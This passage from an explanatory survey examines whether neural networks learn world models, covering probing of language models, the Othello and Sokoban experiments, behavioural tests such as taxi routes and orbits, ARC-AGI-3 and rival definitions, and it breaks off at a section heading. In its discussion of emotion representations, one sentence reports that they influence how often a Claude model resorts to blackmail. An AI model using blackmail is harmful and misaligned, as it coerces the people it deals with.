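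The definition also leaves out actions, which makes it weaker than the reinforcement learning sense of "world model". A network that only tracks the corridor robot's cell would meet it. The definition is stricter in another way, because the predictor in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent doesn't qualify until someone finds a simplified state inside it.

### Place and time in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world inside Meta's Llama-2 language models. They entered the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With the largest model, $R^2$ was 0.91 for places not used to train the probe. It was 0.84 for the years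 historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the geography might come from the probe rather than from Llama-2. If Llama-2 encodes only which country a place is in, a probe can learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. For a place in the missing country, about 16% of other places were predicted to be closer to its true location than the place itself was, compared with about 7% when the country was included and 50% for guessing. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real map.

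They also found individual neurons that respond to place or date. Holding one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the smallest Llama-2 model predicted for a famous song, film and book. This is causal evidence, but from very few cases. They conclude that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but state explicitly that a map of places is not a dynamic causal model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further and presents both Othello-GPT and these maps as evidence of world models inside language models.

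Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that the maps meet their "learned" condition. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map, because texts about neighbouring places tend to use the same vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears with, and averaged the vectors of the words in each place name. The averages predicted the places' coordinates with an $R^2$ between 0.50 and 0.59. Spelling was one source of information, since the names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

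Llama-2 did much better, with even its smallest version reaching about 0.88. Processing the name in context accounted for most of the gain. But a predictor given only each place's country would have reached 0.96. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position. He also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name. These vectors had a typical error of 2,448 km, compared with 758 km for Llama-2.

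The probe locates places more precisely from Llama-2's representations than from these simple word associations, but most of the information it recovers is which country a place is in. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models, since the extra accuracy could come from a map or from richer associations. His comparison shows that a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

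The two explanations may also be less opposed than they sound. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, consider words that lie along some continuum, such as months, years or places. They assume that how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together depends only on how common each is and on the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

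$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

Real text fits this pattern well. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such statistics have a regular shape. Months form a circle, years form a rippled curve, and a linear probe can recover the year from the vectors. The circle of months remained at moderate vector sizes even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

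The proof explains why the map is so easy to read. It also suggests that word statistics have this structure because the world does. A representation built from them could therefore satisfy Craik's requirement that a model share the structure of what it models. But only an intervention can show whether the network uses that structure to predict anything.

The same gap appears in 2026 work on emotions, which resembles the sentiment neuron on a larger scale. Barenholtz describes research by Sofroniew and colleagues, who could read from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 which emotion a character in a story feels, even when the story doesn't name it. Some of that success needs no understanding of the plot, since averaged word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time on similar stories. But Sofroniew and colleagues also report that these representations affect the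 model's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail, an effect that the comparison with word vectors can't explain.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a network can develop something like a model of the future as well as a map of the present. The agent in the study plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A box pushed into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent is a recurrent network with no explicit transition model. It runs three rounds of computation before each move, and its activations form a grid that matches the board.

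Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. The probes predicted both directions far better than similar probes that received the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

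As the agent calculated, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some cases, a longer route that worked replaced an obvious but impossible one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 more rounds of calculation, the routes became more accurate. The agent began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the stage of training when the probes began to work.

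For the intervention, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and a directional signal at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Same, with random vectors | Box goes the long way | Same, with random vectors |
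|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent plans, if planning means forming possible courses of action, evaluating them by their consequences and acting on the result. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest, because it consists mainly of examples in which a bad route disappears. The agent is an awkward case for version C of the claim, which calls for a distinct predictive component, because it appears to plan without one. Agents of this type also outperform MuZero at Sokoban. But one puzzle game is far from general intelligence, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

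The probes also don't recover a full transition model. They predict what will happen given what the agent is going to do, whereas $P(s' \mid s, a)$ also covers actions it would never take. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter test for models that make rollouts, in which a single edit should launch the whole intended trajectory, not just change the next reading. The Sokoban experiment doesn't meet that standard because the researchers repeated part of their edit at every step.

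### Maps that a model has but hardly uses

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) apply the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg to larger language models and to new worlds presented in the prompt. In the basic version, each square of a 4 × 4 grid is named after a fruit. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk between neighbouring squares, without showing the grid. A few pairs of fruits then illustrate the task, which is to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given one.

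Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues had found that language models fail at this task even when they have formed a representation of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues put worked demonstrations before the question, each with the fruits in different places so that the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose for nine models from seven families, but a probe could recover which fruits were neighbours equally well with or without the demonstrations.

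The difference was in how much the models used the map. The researchers erased it from the activations and compared the damage with that from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. In the three models they examined most closely, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, erasing the map did more extra damage when the prompt included demonstrations. The demonstrations also moved the map to a different set of directions in the activations, where later layers could apparently use it better. A probe can therefore find an accurate map that contributes little to the answer, and the same model can pass or fail the causal test depending on the prompt. Some researchers object that such intervention tests are circular.

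Probing is also limited by the investigator's choice of what to look for. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions." Black and white seemed the natural description of an Othello board, and researchers who searched for it with linear probes nearly missed a representation that was there. The form of the probe matters too. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses curved functions of place and date to search Llama-2, where Gurnee and Tegmark had used straight directions. In Othello, researchers could list the 64 squares and check every one. For most situations a language model reads about, nobody has a complete list of what the state includes, so a failed search doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of it.

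## World models judged by behaviour

A researcher who doesn't know what to look for inside a network can study its outputs instead. In this sense, a system has a world model if it responds as it would if it tracked the state correctly and knew what could follow from it, however it produces those responses. The simplest test is to measure how often its next prediction is legal. Othello-GPT's predictions were legal 99.99% of the time, but a program that doesn't track the state at all can score almost as high.

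### Why a legal next move proves little

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe such a program. It plays a version of Connect-4 in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until all are full. A player may choose any column that still has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column. The program ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random.

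Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs. It can then contain any number from 0 to 1,000, which makes 1,001 possibilities, and in 1,000 of them it isn't full. The share of states in which none of the seven columns is full is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

So in more than 99% of states the program can't make an illegal move. With columns of six, as in the ordinary game, this would be true in only 34% of states. The program has no information about the board in either case.

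Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-step predictions are perfect has recovered the rules completely, because a sequence of moves is legal only if every move in it is. Near-perfect predictions guarantee much less. In the tall grid, the board affects which moves are legal only in the rare states where a column is full, so an average over all states hides the program's failures there.

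Their alternative uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, though it may be long.

The corridor shows why it matters how many moves ahead we look. Suppose the robot's wheels never slip and it may not drive into a wall. Starting from cell 1, the histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end in cell 2, so the same moves can follow them. A robot in cell 2 and a robot in cell 3 can both go left or right next, so we have to look two moves ahead to tell them apart. The sequence "left, left" is possible from cell 3, but from cell 2 the second move would hit the wall. In the tall Connect-4 grid, telling a column with three discs from one with five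 takes 996 more discs in that column.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two measures. *Compression* measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. *Distinction* uses histories that lead to different states, and compares the continuations that separate them in the model with those that separate them in reality. Its recall score is the share of the true separating continuations that the model also treats as separating, and its precision score is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct.

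A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction. The random Connect-4 program has perfect compression because it allows every move after every history, but its recall for distinction is zero.

A real language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed only if every token in it had a probability above 1%. Their compression test was strict. They generated 30 continuations after one history and counted a failure if even one of them was not allowed after the other history.

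### Taxi rides through an impossible Manhattan

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applied its measures to networks trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks never saw the map, just as Othello-GPT never saw the board.

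One network learned from shortest routes. Another learned from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the streets' lengths to simulate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city. The researchers then tested all three on new pairs of starting points and destinations. In the detour test, they replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

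| Test | Shortest routes | Routes varied for traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
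| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could usually read the car's position from its activations. But the network rarely recovered from being sent the wrong way, whereas a driver with a map would plan a new route from the next corner.

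The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. For the random-walk network, they generated 6,400 routes between random intersections and looked for a set of streets that would make those routes possible. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that leave the intersection heading east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

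It's less clear how much this matters, because a model can be incoherent by a strict measure and still be reliable at the task someone needs it for. The random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states and implied an absurd map, yet it handled detours almost perfectly until the researchers replaced most of its turns. Even when they replaced three in four turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, it completed about half of its routes.

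The other two networks probably failed because their training data contained only efficient routes, with no wrong turns. The shortest-route network also had less data than the random-walk network, 120 million tokens compared with 4.7 billion. But the network trained on traffic-varied routes had 1.7 billion tokens and was no more robust than the shortest-route network, so the variety of routes seems to matter more than the amount of data.

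The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on games of random legal moves and the other on championship games. The network trained on random games scored 98% for compression and at least 99% for both distinction precision and distinction recall. The championship network scored 0% for compression, 65% for distinction precision and 27% for distinction recall. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship network.

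Whether a network trained on Othello has a world model therefore has no single answer, even for one architecture. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games show only a small part of what the rules allow. But the network trained on those games also had far fewer of them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The same paper includes a small test in which ordinary language models had to work out from a list of clues how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it usually accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, for a compression score of 21%. The result is evidence that a model can solve such puzzles without treating equivalent sets of clues alike, but it is weaker evidence about what current models can't do,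 because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### What a network learns easily

The tests so far have examined a network's behaviour on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network learns a new task. Its *inductive bias probe* starts from the idea that a few examples always leave many answers open, so a learner's choice among them shows what it treats as similar. The probe uses only the answers the network gives after further training, not its activations, as the name might suggest.

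One of their test worlds is almost identical to the corridor. A marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and a network learns to predict the next move. The researchers then give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences. They look at the labels it gives to new sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of examples.

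Let $\phi(x)$ be the position in which sequence $x$ ends and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ the label that the network predicts after training on the examples $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{respecting state} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

A network that generalises by position will give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place. If the sequences end in different places, their labels will match only by chance. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state.

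A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its most likely next move was always legal. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter lines.

The networks were more likely to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. In the corridor, those are cells 2, 3 and 4, the same cells that a robot with only a wall sensor can't tell apart. The researchers found a similar pattern in Othello. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Training a network to predict the next move seems to favour the information needed for that prediction, much as MuZero's training favours whatever affects the score.

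The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained them to judge whether black or white had more discs. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one trained from scratch. The experiments therefore suggest that the networks have a partial or distorted model of the board rather than none.

### Orbits without gravity

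The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper is modelled on an episode in the history of astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The experiment tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

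They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. It did this extremely well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new systems. Then they gave it a small amount of further training to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, the network's predictions were poor.

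The researchers next trained it on the forces in about 9,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't include the distance at all. When the researchers applied the same search to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

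Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so these formulas shouldn't be read as laws the network had learned. If the predictions are simply bad, the formula is likely to change from sample to sample. The comparison with the simple predictor is more informative, because it shows that the examples were enough for a learner with the right state. Learning to predict orbits hadn't given the network that state in a form it could easily use.

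The researchers also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten of the forces, and had to fill in the remaining forces without being told what the numbers were. Most of the results were poor. The models had almost certainly encountered Newton's law in training, because it is in textbooks, but they didn't apply it here. This test used only five solar systems and was much smaller than the main experiment.

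### How to get Newton from the same kind of network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. A transformer begins with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such distorted coordinates.

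They made three changes and tested them on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun:

- They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points started out similar.
- They added small random errors to the past positions during training. Without these, the network's own errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than tokens, whatever the amount of data.
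- They limited the network to the two most recent positions.

With the first two changes and a memory of 100 positions, the network predicted well, but its activations mainly encoded ellipses. A linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the network could use just two positions, the probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

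The reason lies in the mathematics of motion. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and the time between steps, $\Delta t$, is short, then

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec{r}_t}{\lVert \vec{r}_t \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms say where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line, and the last term is the sun's pull. Two positions are enough for this calculation, but they give a network little opportunity to fit a curve to the planet's past.

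The reply greatly weakens one interpretation of the orbit experiment, that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics by training on prediction. The earlier network failed at least partly because of its tokens and long memory. However, Liu and colleagues looked for forces with linear probes and didn't repeat the test that the earlier network had failed, which was learning to predict forces from a few examples. Given two positions and a fixed sun, their network also had little left to calculate except the sun's pull. And they chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which scientists studying an unknown system wouldn't know.

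Their most interesting result may be that the network with the longer memory predicted better. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out the noise, while a calculation from two positions is sensitive to it. A developer who chose the network with the most accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one.

That would be reasonable for this problem. For a single planet and a fixed sun, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel are enough to predict everything that follows, so they count as a state just as position and velocity do. Newton's description is better when something disturbs the ellipse, such as a second large planet or a rocket engine. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument, though they call it speculation and didn't test their networks in such cases.

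### Learning a new world by exploring it

In all these experiments, the network trains on an enormous amount of data from one world before anyone tests it. A person can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few minutes by trying things out. Several groups are now testing whether AI systems can do the same.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part procedure called WorldTest. Joshua Tenenbaum, who argues for building modelling machinery into AI systems, is a co-author. An AI system first explores an environment with no reward, goal or time limit, and can reset it at any time. The system then faces a task in a changed version of that environment. Exploring without a goal matters because a system that knows the goal can learn a policy for it without learning much else.

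Their AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, ranging from simulated plants to versions of strategy games. Each world comes with three tasks:

- In masked-frame prediction, the system sees a sequence with parts covered up and chooses from six options what is behind the cover at the end.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes partway through, and the system has to say when.
- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

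Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with language models. The people scored 90.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, the best of the original five models, and Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 39.9%. Opus 4.6 did best at planning (55.8%) and worst at detecting changes (19.8%). Much stronger models have come out since.

The human figure is higher than a typical participant's score. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers took the 80th percentile of their scores, then averaged these over all the problems. They chose the 80th percentile because many online participants make little effort. The high scores on different problems may come from different people, so no one person necessarily did that well overall. Each model had only one attempt at each problem.

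The more revealing differences are in how people and models explored. Resets and waiting made up about a quarter of the different actions that people tried, but less than 7% of those tried by any model. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to isolate the effect of one change. It is hard to learn a rule without seeing it in operation, and people triggered 92.5% of the rules at least once while exploring, whereas the original models triggered 69% to 83%.

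An agent given the true program behind each environment, and therefore a perfect transition model, still did significantly worse than people on all three types of task in the benchmark. A poor score therefore doesn't show that a system's model of the environment is wrong, because the system may be using an accurate model badly. The result also counts against version E of the claim, which holds that a world model is nearly enough for general intelligence.

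Such tests work only if the environments are new to the system. Warrier and colleagues follow three requirements for "novel games" from Ying and colleagues (2025): the games should have an unfamiliar structure, be intuitive to people, and vary both in their rules and in how a player can learn them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, describes a more technical check. The foundation looks for a single program that solves two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If one exists, the games are probably too similar.

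### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the setup

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has at most seven kinds of action and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation says this requires four abilities: exploring, modelling the environment, choosing goals and planning.

The score depends on how few actions the player uses. If a good human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

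$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the human. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing, so a system that can test its ideas in a mental or written model has an advantage over one that has to test them in the game.

The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but this does not mean a typical person can. Ten people tried each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them completed every level.

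When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a set of 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with a provider adapter. In a separate competition, where entries had to solve the games without an outside company's model, the winner scored 72.56%.

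OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the harness let it keep its previous reasoning and condense a history that had grown too long. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. A system that keeps losing its record of what it has tried can't learn how a game works. The low scores in the spring therefore partly measured memory, and were weak evidence that the models couldn't learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

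A high score shows that a system can work out new games as efficiently as good human players, but not whether it does so with an explicit transition model. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding one. The team includes Angjoo Kanazawa, who expects a clearly defined world model to supply what language models lack. In their system, a language model writes a program that predicts the next observation after any action. The system checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan until a prediction is wrong. The language model then revises the program.

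On the 25 public games, this raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% with ordinary coding tools to 99.2%. The ARC Prize Foundation warns against treating public scores as progress toward general intelligence, because designers can study the public games and because those games are easier than the private ones. In the foundation's own early tests, a purpose-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

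Comparisons within the same system are more informative. Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested each version on the ten hardest public games, using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past observations | 62.3% |
| Without searching the program for plans | 59.2% |
| With notes in prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
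| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points, which is good evidence for version A, the claim that a world model helps. But removing the search lowered the score by about as much, even though the model still had its program. On one level, the program had correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, yet the version without search needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. Like the AutumnBench agent that knew the true rules, this version had an accurate model but used it poorly.

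The advantage also shrinks when the language model reasons for longer. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of 21 public games at medium effort without the added machinery and 19 with it. At maximum effort, it won 19 without the machinery and all 21 with it. With longer reasoning, the model may do some of the program's work itself, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

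### Why the tests disagree

Different tests can produce opposite results on nearly identical networks. The Othello network trained on random games passes the tests of probing, intervention, compression and distinction. A transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2025, also on 20 million games, chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the inductive bias probe. Both results can be right, because a network may use the board to choose moves without using it to generalise from a hundred new examples. Even tests of the same ability can produce different results, because each tester must make several choices that affect the outcome.

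The result depends on which world model the tester looks for. The network that fits ellipses fails a test for Newton's model but passes one for Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that in both kinds of experiment, someone has to propose a model before testing for it. A system that represents its environment accurately but in an unexpected way may therefore appear to have no model.

Even when everyone agrees on what the world is, the tester has to decide how much detail the model must capture. A network that treats cells 2, 3 and 4 of a five-cell corridor as one state has an inaccurate model of the corridor. That state is enough to determine which moves are legal next, but not how many moves remain before the wall. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the robot will need to stop in a particular cell.

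How much error a test allows can change the verdict. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk taxi network scored 100% for compression, but it scored 50% over full continuations. The longer test is more demanding partly because a pair of routes fails if even one continuation in 30 is bad. The same mistake would count for little in a test based on average accuracy.

Finally, the result depends on which situations the tester chooses. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips between the kinds of places that taxi passengers travel between. When the researchers picked the start and destination uniformly from the whole map, about a quarter of its routes were invalid, and with frequent detours almost all of them were. A company that only needed directions for ordinary rides might reasonably call this an adequate model of Manhattan, but an ambulance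 service that has to drive around closed streets could not.

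## Proposals for a single definition, tried on hard cases

Researchers need a definition of a world model before they can test whether a system has one. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed definitions for the whole field. Even systems as familiar as a chess program and a chatbot have world models under some of these definitions but not others.

### What each definition asks for

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, sort world models by two functions: "constructing internal representations to understand the mechanisms of the world", and predicting future states to guide decisions. A system needs only one of these to count as a world model, so their survey covers video generators such as Sora as well as the knowledge stored in language models. The division is hard to apply. For example, they put Ha and Schmidhuber's agent on the understanding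 side, although it learned to play Doom entirely inside its model's predictions.

Fei-Fei Li's essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, June 2026) sorts world models by what they output. A *renderer* outputs observations, a *simulator* outputs the state and a *planner* outputs actions. Li considers them "three projections of a single underlying understanding". She classes Genie 3 as a renderer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that this taxonomy classifies a model's outputs and leaves open what the model is.

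Other definitions require the model to respond to actions. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, start from the transition model of reinforcement learning, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, but their "world" also includes emotions, social situations and evolution. In their example, someone sees a stranger crying and imagines offering help. The stranger might stop crying or be grateful, and the helper might end up tired. They say a world model is for reasoning and thought experiments, not for making videos. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses nearly the same definition.

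Tian and colleagues require more in WorldFoundry. Their "generative world model" is a learned system that "infers and maintains a persistent environmental state". An action must change that state in a way that affects later predictions, and each new observation must revise it. If someone knocks over a vase and the camera turns away and back, the vase should still be on the floor. If a new picture shows that someone has picked it up, the model should update its state to match. Tian and colleagues call generators without these abilities "foundational generative models".

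*OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds long-term memory and requires the model to build its representations from perception. It explicitly excludes text-to-video generation, code generation, web search and videos of talking avatars, the last because they are mainly entertainment.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, replace the yes-or-no question with three levels:

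- A level 1 model predicts one step ahead, with or without actions.
- A level 2 model produces rollouts that stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the laws of the domain.
- A level 3 model also revises itself. When its predictions keep failing, it finds the cause, makes a lasting correction and tests the correction before relying on it.

Chu and colleagues apply the levels to physical, digital, social and scientific worlds. Their digital world includes web navigation and software. Zeng, Hua and colleagues leave these out because such tasks usually involve no understanding of the physical world.

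The Shanghai definition describes a world model as "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world", built with finite computing resources. On this view, video consists mostly of irrelevant detail, such as lighting and texture, and a world model keeps only what is needed to reason about the physical situation. Prediction is a way to test and improve the model's understanding.

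In mid-2025, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. This definition doesn't require prediction. A database of people's addresses qualifies, and so does the document open in a word processor. Marcus contrasts his definition with the transition-function sense, which he doubts will be enough for general intelligence. He concedes, though, that a broad enough reading of "state" might cover any sort of model.

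The table compares the definitions on five questions. A model is "explicit" here if someone can point to where it stores a particular fact.

| Definition | Must it predict? | Must it respond to actions? | Must it be learned? | Must it be explicit? | Must an agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Predict or "understand" | No | Not stated | No | No |
| Xing and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Meant for one |
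| Chu and colleagues | Yes | From level 2 | At least partly | No | No |
| Zeng, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Implied | No | Not stated |
| *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* | Yes, to aid understanding | Yes | Implied | No | Meant for one |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| World Labs | Not if it is a planner | No | Implied | Only simulators | No |
| Marcus | No | No | No | Yes | No |

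No requirement is common to all the definitions in the table. Prediction is the most common, and the definition that most clearly omits it is also the only one that always requires an explicit representation. None of the definitions requires an agent to be using the model. Chu and colleagues say explicitly that a weather emulator can be a level 2 world model with no planner attached. Craik, by contrast, expected an organism to use its model to choose what to do.

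### Seven hard cases

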